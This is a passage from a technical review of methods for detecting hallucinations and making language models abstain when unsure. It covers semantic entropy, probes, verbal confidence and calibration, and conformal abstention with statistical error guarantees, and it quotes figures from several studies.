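For a short question, the system generates eleven answers instead of one, then checks them for entailment. Checking ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. For the biographies, generating 18 new answers for each of about seven claims adds nearly 130 answers per biography. In a University of Oxford news item, Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The extra computation is easier to accept for a medical question than for a free chatbot with millions of users.

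A related method, SelfCheckGPT, also relies on repeated answers. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced it in 2023 for chatbots that show only their text. Instead of grouping the answers and computing an entropy, one version asks the model to check them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, ran it with five samples. Each check returned "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which counted as 0, 1 and 0.5, and the system declined to answer if the average was too high. Three yeses, a no and a "not applicable" would average 0.3. On a mixed set of 200 questions, going from 11 calls to the model to 21 did not help, with accuracy at 0.649 and 0.644. (An even simpler check, which asks only twice, comes up in the section on SimpleQA.)

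*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removes the need to sample once training is over. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. The researchers computed semantic entropy by repeated sampling for a set of training questions, labelled each as high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. Nobody has to mark answers right or wrong, because the labels come from the entropy. The researchers also tested probes that use the vectors from just before the model begins its answer, so a system could decline without generating anything. The probe can at best reproduce the entropy score, including its mistakes.

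### Scores that depended on the marking

Any AUROC for error detection depends on how answers are judged to be errors. Many researchers have used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries, and marked an answer wrong if its score against the reference answer fell below 0.3. The ROUGE-L version finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words in it.

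This can fail on very simple cases. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, and so does the reference's only word. The combined score is

2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29,

so a correct answer counts as a fabrication because it is a full sentence. A detector that merely gives long answers low confidence will then appear to detect fabrications.

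*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this mattered. Three people marked 200 answers from the small model Mistral 7B, including many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. The human verdict agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's "wrong" verdicts and 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers then tested several detectors using both ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini marking. The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, without worked examples in the prompt.

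| Detector | Marked by ROUGE | Marked by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Eigenscore and effective rank both measure how widely a model's internal vectors spread. Effective rank looked best of the four under ROUGE, but semantic entropy was ahead under the better marking. Semantic entropy was also the most stable detector. Its average over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.751 to 0.760. The main results from Farquhar and colleagues do not have the problem with ROUGE, since GPT-4 marked those answers.

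Semantic entropy performed only slightly better than counting words. Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer, as Agnimo and colleagues also found for unsupported passages. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the variation in length had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Length is a poor basis for abstention because a model can give a long correct answer or a short invented one, but a method that requires ten samples and dozens of entailment checks ought to beat it by more than about 0.02.

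Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar weakness in the benchmarks. On some widely used test sets, a baseline that only compared texts, without access to the models, achieved near-perfect detection by exploiting how the sets had been built. They then tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models, controlling for these shortcuts. Most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on labelled examples, one of them Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own.

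### The same wrong answer every time

Better marking does not help with errors that a model repeats in every sample. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the research, saying that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is both confident and systematic. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew, and that four representative detection methods all performed poorly on them. A probe that drew on a second model did better. If larger models make fewer arbitrary mistakes, consistent ones will make up a growing share of the total, and repeated sampling will catch a smaller share.

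In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on facts the model knows. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in its most likely reply and in five more replies generated with some randomness. Then they put the same question inside a slightly different prompt. In one version, a child working on a school project asks for help with the tricky parts. In another, two students named Alice and Bob take a test, and the prompt contains small spelling mistakes. They kept the cases where the model now gave a wrong answer.

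They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set a threshold for each that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above the threshold. A system that abstained only below the threshold would have given all of these wrong answers, even though the model could answer each of those questions correctly. A stricter threshold would have rejected more correct answers, because many of them had low certainty.

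Errors with low semantic entropy overlapped between prompts more than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues collected these errors for the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA questions under each of two prompts. Of all the questions in either collection, 19% were in both, compared with 7% for random selections of errors of the same size. Chat training also made certainty less informative. In about a fifth of wrong answers, the first word had a probability of at least 0.5 for the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 for the chat version. Gemma 2 was about as confident in its errors with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

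The Alice and Bob prompt may exaggerate the problem. It describes Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer the questions, and mentions that guessing earns more than leaving a blank, so a model could be imitating a weak student. But confident errors also appeared with the child's request, which contains no such hint. Repetition can fail because all the samples come from the same prompt, so if its wording leads the model to a wrong answer, every sample may be wrong in the same way. Both prompts illustrate this, since the model answered correctly when the question was asked in another form.

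### Adding a probe for correctness

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how confident errors affect a system that must keep its error rate below a limit. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many answers had a semantic entropy of zero, some of them correct and some false.

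An entropy threshold cannot separate true answers from false ones when they have the same entropy. Suppose 200 answers have an entropy of zero and 30 of them are false. Even the strictest threshold accepts all 200, so the error rate is 15%, and a hospital that requires an error rate of 5% or less cannot use the system. AUROC can still be high in this case, because it also includes the easier comparisons between low-entropy and high-entropy answers. Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA was a respectable 0.844.

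Phillips and colleagues' remedy was a second probe, trained on questions where they knew whether the model had answered correctly. It reads the model's internal vector just before the answer begins and estimates the probability that the answer will be right. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and it often rated the false ones as riskier. Its AUROC for Qwen on TriviaQA was 0.888, higher than that of semantic entropy. It did worse than semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884) and Ministral 8B (0.750 against 0.823), and the two tied at 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B. The better signal depends on the model, so someone choosing a method would have to test both on the model they plan to use.

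The two scores were only moderately correlated, so Phillips and colleagues combined them with a small regression. They described the improvement in AUROC as consistent across the three data sets, but their detailed results are weaker. This table gives AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
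| Probe for correctness | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy + correctness | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Both probes | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |

Adding the correctness probe to full semantic entropy helped overall on TriviaQA but hurt slightly on the other two datasets. On all three, it raised AUROC for Qwen and lowered it for Llama and Ministral. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences may be due to chance.

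The last row may be the more useful result. The two probes together need no repeated answers, yet on TriviaQA they came within 0.002 of semantic entropy, which used ten samples. They trailed it by about 0.03 on the biomedical questions and about 0.04 on the medical questions.

Phillips and colleagues also tested whether the system kept its promises. They chose target error rates between 5% and 30%, set a threshold for each on separate questions, and measured how far the error rate on new questions was from the target. With semantic entropy, the average gap was 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. Adding the correctness probe reduced the gap to 5 points on TriviaQA but increased it to 16 and 49 on the others. The MedicalQA figures include cases where no threshold worked and the system answered nothing, which Phillips and colleagues scored using the model's overall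 error rate. The models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, so there were few right answers to find. (The section on conformal abstention covers thresholds that come with a guarantee.)

### Changing the angle of the question

If a prompt can lead every sample to the same error, varying the prompt should reveal some errors that repetition misses. Nguyen and colleagues developed this idea into a method called aspect-based causal abstention. Their opening example is "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all confidently answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel by Victor Hugo. The models gave other answers when the researchers asked them to consider written records. The question doesn't specify the novel or a period in the cathedral's history, so the researchers argue that a system should not give one definite answer.

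The method begins with two copies of the model. One proposes angles from which to consider the question, and the other rejects those that are irrelevant or not based on facts. For a question about the most popular sport in Japan in 2001, the final angles included how many people take part and how many watch. The two copies also jointly assign each angle a weight. The system then generates several lines of reasoning and answers for each angle and picks a representative answer for each.

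To measure disagreement, the system turns the representative answers into vectors whose directions reflect their meaning, and finds their weighted average direction. It then computes the average angle between the answers and that direction. If this angle is above 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the system abstains and explains the conflict. For example, two equally weighted answers at right angles are each 45 degrees from the average, so the system abstains. If they are 40 degrees apart, each is 20 degrees from the average, and the system combines them into one answer. The system also abstains if the average direction is close to that of phrases like "I don't know".

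The method is less causal than its name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each angle's weight by an estimate of how far to trust its answers. They take this estimate from a causal inference method that adds a correction to a simple average. Their correction sums the differences between each answer's score and the mean score for its line of reasoning, so it is always zero. The estimate is therefore the average of the answers' probability scores, an ordinary measure of confidence.

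The new method still did well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, 84 of which have no definite answer. GPT-4.1 declined 40 of those 84 when asked directly, 47 with SelfCheckGPT and 81 with the new method, which wrongly declined only 15 of the other 733. The gain was much smaller on AbstainQA, a set of academic questions, half of them unanswerable. Overall accuracy was 0.696, compared with 0.693 for the best alternative, and a simpler method in which other copies of the model review the answer declined more of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with semantic entropy.

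The method also needs many model calls, about 25 per question. And a model can be wrong from every angle. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini examine 209 AbstainQA questions that the system answered but should have declined. In 170 of them, Gemini found no contradictions between the different angles and no expressions of doubt.

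## Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence next to its answer takes much less computation than having it consider the question from several angles, which can take 25 calls. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to state its confidence and told it how many points it would earn for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Selective risk fell from 52% to 36%, but coverage fell from 97% to 56%.

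### Probabilities, stated numbers and hedges

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Its confidence may show up as a token probability, such as 92% for "Canberra", as a stated number, such as "Confidence: 0.80", or as a hedge, such as "I think". The token probability is part of the calculation that produces the answer. The stated number and the hedge are text the model generates like any other. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk about their confidence, but not how often those people are right.

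Verbal confidence is a model's own statement of how sure it is, and researchers usually ask for it as a number. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers do not reveal token probabilities. Zong and colleagues compared stated numbers with token probabilities for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The correlation was about 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the two measures predicted about equally well whether an answer was right.

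Hedges such as "I think" are harder to use because they have no fixed probability, so a system has to turn them into numbers before applying a threshold. Zong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' words and internal probabilities only partly agreed, and others in which training on human ratings made models' language more overconfident.

### P(True) and P(IK)

It is also possible to ask about confidence in words but read the reply as a probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model its own answer to a question and asked whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". *EpiCaR* (2026) uses a similar score with "yes" and "no":

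confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model gives a 60% probability to "yes", 20% to "no" and the rest to other words, its confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Because the model gives its judgement in a single word, the probability is no longer split between different wordings of the same fact.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the models' answers overall. Showing the models five of their own attempts before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with computer programs and worked maths solutions. The models found it harder to judge their own answers than answers written by people.

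Another test by Kadavath and colleagues is discouraging for abstention. They replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and even the largest model chose it too rarely. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and adding 20 worked examples did not help. Choosing "none of the above" differs from saying "I don't know", but both require the model to pass over answers that look plausible.

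P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict these labels. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on programming, 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on story completion.

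The same distinction applies to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before the reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can answer the question, which is close to P(IK). Confidence stated afterwards is about one particular answer, like P(True).

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

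ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|.

n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total, so bins with more answers get more weight. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
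| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.19, but it depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence is 78%, accuracy is 63% and the ECE is 0.15, because the underconfidence in the last row cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. A low ECE also doesn't make a confidence score useful. A model that gave all of these answers 63% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

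### Post-training and recalibration

Companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot through post-training, which often includes rewarding the model for replies that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that post-training damaged the model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in an Anthropic model and explained that this kind of training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single adjustment largely fixed the Anthropic model's calibration on three tests.

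The adjustment was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before softmax turns them into probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5. At that value, the scores of 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example become 1.6, 0.4 and 0, and the leading option's probability falls from 94% to 67%.

A stated probability p has no raw score, but its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), can serve as one. Platt scaling multiplies the score by one constant and adds another:

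new p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log odds + b))).

Temperature scaling is the case where a = 1/T and b = 0. With either method, the designer picks the constants that best fit a set of questions with known answers. In the example above, T = 3.5 turns 95%, 75% and 40% into 70%, 58% and 47%, and the ECE drops from 0.19 to 0.01.

Recalibration improves decisions if the designer sets the confidence threshold from the penalty for an error. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses L = 2, an answer is worth giving when confidence is above 67%. Using the original confidence figures, a system would give 80 answers, get 27 wrong and score −1. After recalibration, it would give 50 answers, get 15 wrong and score 5.

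But recalibrating the scores, for example by halving them all, leaves the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays at a poor 0.59 (counting ties as half). No threshold can remove those 15 errors without also removing the 35 right answers that share their score. GPT-4o mini has this problem on PopQA. Zong and colleagues found that most of the answers it chose to give had a stated confidence between 0.9 and 1, including many wrong ones, and rescaling would lower all of those numbers together. With the same prompt, GPT-5 mini used much more of the scale, and its ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o mini.

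*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides calibration methods into those that rescale a score and those that change the model that produces it. Changing the model through training can do more than rescaling. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors had low stated confidence after such training.

### Stated confidence in recent models

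ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions covered imagined physical scenes, exact calculations and particular words in well-known books. A quarter were impossible to answer without special access, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

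The 15 models were scored with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score needs no bins, and it improves when a model gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

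Random guessing is an easy standard for a model that gets most questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly, so stating 83% every time would have earned it 0.143. Its actual confidence improved on that by 28%. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have earned 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence halved the score. The two totals are almost equal, but the person was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (This is a comparison with only one person.)

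GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the impossible questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

### Answers in everyday use

Most people who use a chatbot see a single answer with no confidence score. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* examines how reliable such answers are over time. The British fact-checking charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of those questions. Their criteria included accuracy, consistency and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

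Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For these answers, a short qualification such as "in England" or "this may have changed" would have been better than a refusal. In a few cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent.

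In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It asked again after publishing each article. Some models then gave corrected answers, often citing the article, but others did not. Grok first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It later dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

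OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. The trial measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the models would have reported low confidence if asked.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Zong and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and also let it decide whether to abstain. They ran GPT-5 mini on all of PopQA with minimal reasoning. (Their appendix gives the model's technical name as "gpt-5.5", so the label may be wrong.) One prompt asked only the question. A second asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and set a score of 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A third added 0.4 points for "I don't know". The full version, I-CALM, also included five norms, such as "Treat all topics with respect and humility" and "Do not make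 assumptions without evidence".

The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 questions.

| Prompt | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 460 | 505 | 35 | 52% |
| Confidence, +1 and −1 | 436 | 412 | 152 | 49% |
| Also +0.4 for "I don't know" | 401 | 288 | 311 | 42% |
| Also norms (I-CALM) | 364 | 200 | 436 | 36% |

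Compared with the plain question, I-CALM avoided 305 wrong answers and lost 96 right ones, about three errors avoided for each right answer lost. The norms alone removed 88 wrong answers and 37 right ones. A prompt that only told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know had a more drastic effect, with coverage of 29% and selective risk of 22%. Asking for a confidence number seems to prevent some over-abstention. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt, coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

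Whenever the model declined a question, it also had to give its best guess. Counting those guesses, 55.5% of all answers were wrong without the norms and 55.0% with them. The error rate hardly changed because a prompt about points and humility contains no facts about the questions, and the model's weights stayed the same. The prompt only changed which questions the model declined. Of the 436 it declined under I-CALM, it guessed about 86 correctly.

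The model did not respond to the points as a rational player would. If abstaining earns γ points, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving only when p − (1 − p) > γ, which means p > (1 + γ)/2. A reward of 0.2 therefore sets the threshold at 60%, and a reward of 0.8 sets it at 90%. Raising the reward should have reduced coverage sharply, but coverage under I-CALM was 59%, 56%, 59% and 61% for rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without the norms, it fell from 69% to 65%.

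Extreme payoffs, tested without the norms, gave similar results. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, GPT-5 mini should always have abstained, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. So it responded to the mention of a reward for abstaining, but only weakly to its size. With the standard payoffs, I-CALM earned an average of 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by declining every question.

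A program can also make the decision. It asks the model for a confidence number, without announcing any points, and keeps only the answers with the highest numbers. At the same coverage of 56%, this gave GPT-5 mini a selective risk of 32%, slightly better than I-CALM's 36%. The two methods were nearly equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. I-CALM was better for Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, with a selective risk of 52% compared with 57%.

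Zong and colleagues measure the quality of abstention as the share of would-be errors that a model withholds minus the share of would-be right answers that it withholds. They report that I-CALM beat the best alternative on this measure by an average of 28.7%, with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

They also tried two other question sets, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA Verified. The table shows selective risk with the plain question and with I-CALM.

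| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% → 35.5% | 14.5% → 13.6% | 87.3% → 87.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.3% → 41.9% | 14.8% → 15.6% | 91.7% → 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% → 32.2% | 7.8% → 8.0% | 72.6% → 69.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% → 51.5% | 43.4% → 28.0% | 94.5% → 90.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% → 70.5% | 59.3% → 46.3% | 95.9% → 93.4% |

On TriviaQA, three of the models made few errors to begin with, so they had little room to improve. Llama's large gain did not come from abstaining. Its selective risk had already fallen to 28.7% with the prompt that offered no reward for "I don't know", when it was still answering 99.5% of the questions. The new wording must have changed either the answers or how the automatic marker scored them.

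On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini declined 26% of the questions, and its error rate on the rest was almost as high as on the full set. It withheld 28% of its wrong answers, but also 17% of its few right ones.

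## An error limit with a statistical guarantee: conformal abstention

A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on one set of questions may not do so on another. On TriviaQA, for example, Phillips and colleagues' semantic entropy thresholds missed their targets by 8 percentage points on average. Conformal abstention adds a safety margin, so a designer can choose an error limit in advance and quantify the risk of exceeding it. The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use examples with known answers to limit errors on new ones.

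### Checking quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, applies conformal abstention to chatbots that misquote the Qur'an and Hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). Chatbots seldom abstain on such subjects. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge and reasoning in Islamic law, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 3.66% of questions, slightly more than other models.

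The quotations came from a competition described in *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025). The organisers asked six language models 251 questions about Islam and told them to cite evidence. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation. ALLaM, a model with 7 billion parameters, got 84% of its verses and 59% of its Hadiths right. Llama 3.1 8B got 5% and 0.5% right.

In one part of the competition, a system received a wrong quotation and had to supply the correct verse or Hadith, or report that none existed. The best team was right 68.2% of the time. A system that always reported that none existed would have scored 67.5%.

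Competitors had to answer in every case, and Rushdi and colleagues added the option to abstain. They combined published model outputs with their own runs, seven in total, and measured how much the seven disagreed about each quotation. The runs came from different families of models, so an error that one model repeats in every sample can still show up as disagreement. To choose the threshold, they split the labelled data 60/40 and used the larger part for calibration.

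On the competition's development set, when the system declined 14% of the quotations, its accuracy on the rest exceeded the leaderboard's reference score. When it declined 44%, its accuracy on the rest was 94% (56% coverage and 6% selective risk). The comparison with the leaderboard is approximate because those scores come from a separate test set whose labels are not public.

Much of that accuracy may come from the easier part of the task, recognising that a quotation is invented. About two thirds of the wrong quotations in the test set had no correct version. If the development set is similar, a system that answered only when all seven runs agreed that a quotation was invented could reach 56% coverage without restoring a single verse. Its answers would still be useful warnings to readers.

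### From a measured error rate to a limit

A selective risk of 6% on a sample does not guarantee 6% on new quotations, because the sample's error rate may be low by chance. A guarantee requires a calibration set of examples with known answers that were not used to build the score. The system answers each example and scores its answer, and the designer marks the answer right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, the designer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The designer then chooses the threshold with the most coverage among those whose bound is below the limit. If no threshold qualifies, that model and score cannot meet the limit with the data available.

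Rushdi and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a 5% chance. It is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 100 accepted answers and no errors, the bound is 2.95%. A 1% limit requires 299 accepted answers with no errors, or 473 with one error. Declined questions do not count, so a system with 56% coverage would need about 534 labelled examples to get 299 accepted answers. A 5% limit requires only 59 accepted answers with no errors.

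The same accuracy can therefore give very different error limits, depending on the number of accepted answers. If a system gets 33 of 35 accepted answers right, its accuracy is 94% but the upper bound on its error rate is 17%. With 330 right out of 350, the bound is about 8%. The competition's development set contained only 50 chatbot responses for each task, although a response often included several quotations.

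Testing many thresholds requires a correction because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With 20 thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 100% (20 × 5%), and a designer who keeps the most permissive threshold that passes is likely to pick one that passed by luck. The simplest correction, the union bound, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. Each of the 20 bounds must then hold with 99.75% confidence, and a 1% limit requires 597 flawless answers instead of 299. Rushdi and colleagues applied this correction. It adds less to their requirement because seven runs can produce only a few levels of disagreement, which leaves few thresholds to test. With seven thresholds, the requirement would be 492.

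### Errors among all questions or among the answers given

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed the original version for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They sampled one main answer and ten others from Google's Gemini Pro, as is done for semantic entropy. In one version of the score, they asked the model how many of the ten matched the main answer, and the system abstained if too few did.

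Their main rule for setting the threshold is simple. If the system gives w wrong answers on n calibration questions, the threshold is acceptable when

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 99 calibration questions and a 5% limit, the system may give up to four wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as a wrong answer. The rule works if the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. Random draws from the same collection meet this condition.

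For a 1% limit, this rule needs only 99 questions without an error, but its guarantee is weaker than Clopper–Pearson's in two ways. It holds on average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold with 95% confidence. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% by this measure, although half of its answers are wrong.

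The difference affected their results. One of their two data sets, Temporal Sequences, consists of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, and these often drew long answers. The table shows averages for a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column is the third column divided by the share of questions answered.

| Score | Declined | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
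|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, compared one at a time | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Matches, counted in one prompt | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Probability of the answer | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

All three scores stayed within the error limit as defined, but with the last one, more than a tenth of the answers a user would see were wrong. The model also declined about twice as many questions with that score as with the others. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, that score did about as well as counting matches.

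### The cost of a strict limit

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) limit selective risk itself. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the score and tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They randomly split the questions into equal calibration and test sets 100 times. The table gives results for five of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. At the 5% limit, coverage is the average over the splits that produced a threshold.

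| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Splits with no threshold, 5% limit | Coverage, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Selective risk, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 52% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39% | 83% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 100% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 94% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 57% | 8.6% |

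At the 10% limit, average selective risk stayed a little below 10% for every model, but the share of questions declined varied a lot. Qwen2.5 14B could answer almost every question because its error rate was already below the limit, while the 3B version had to decline almost half. At the 5% limit, the 3B version declined three quarters of the questions when a threshold could be found at all.

Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula that adds the same margin whether the measured error rate is high or low. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, it would require 14,979 answers with no errors, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, they found no threshold with it in any split for six of the seven models.

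A weak score can make the system almost useless. If a score were unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and a model that is wrong 35% of the time could meet a 5% limit only by luck. Vicuna 13B, which had that error rate on the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA, came close to this case. The method found no threshold for a 5% limit in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the model answered only 4% of the questions, and its average selective risk was 5.5%, above the limit.

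The guarantee allows for such cases because it covers the whole procedure. With high probability, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the limit. When nearly every attempt finds nothing, the few thresholds that pass may have done so because the calibration set was unusually favourable, so a designer should not have 95% confidence in them.

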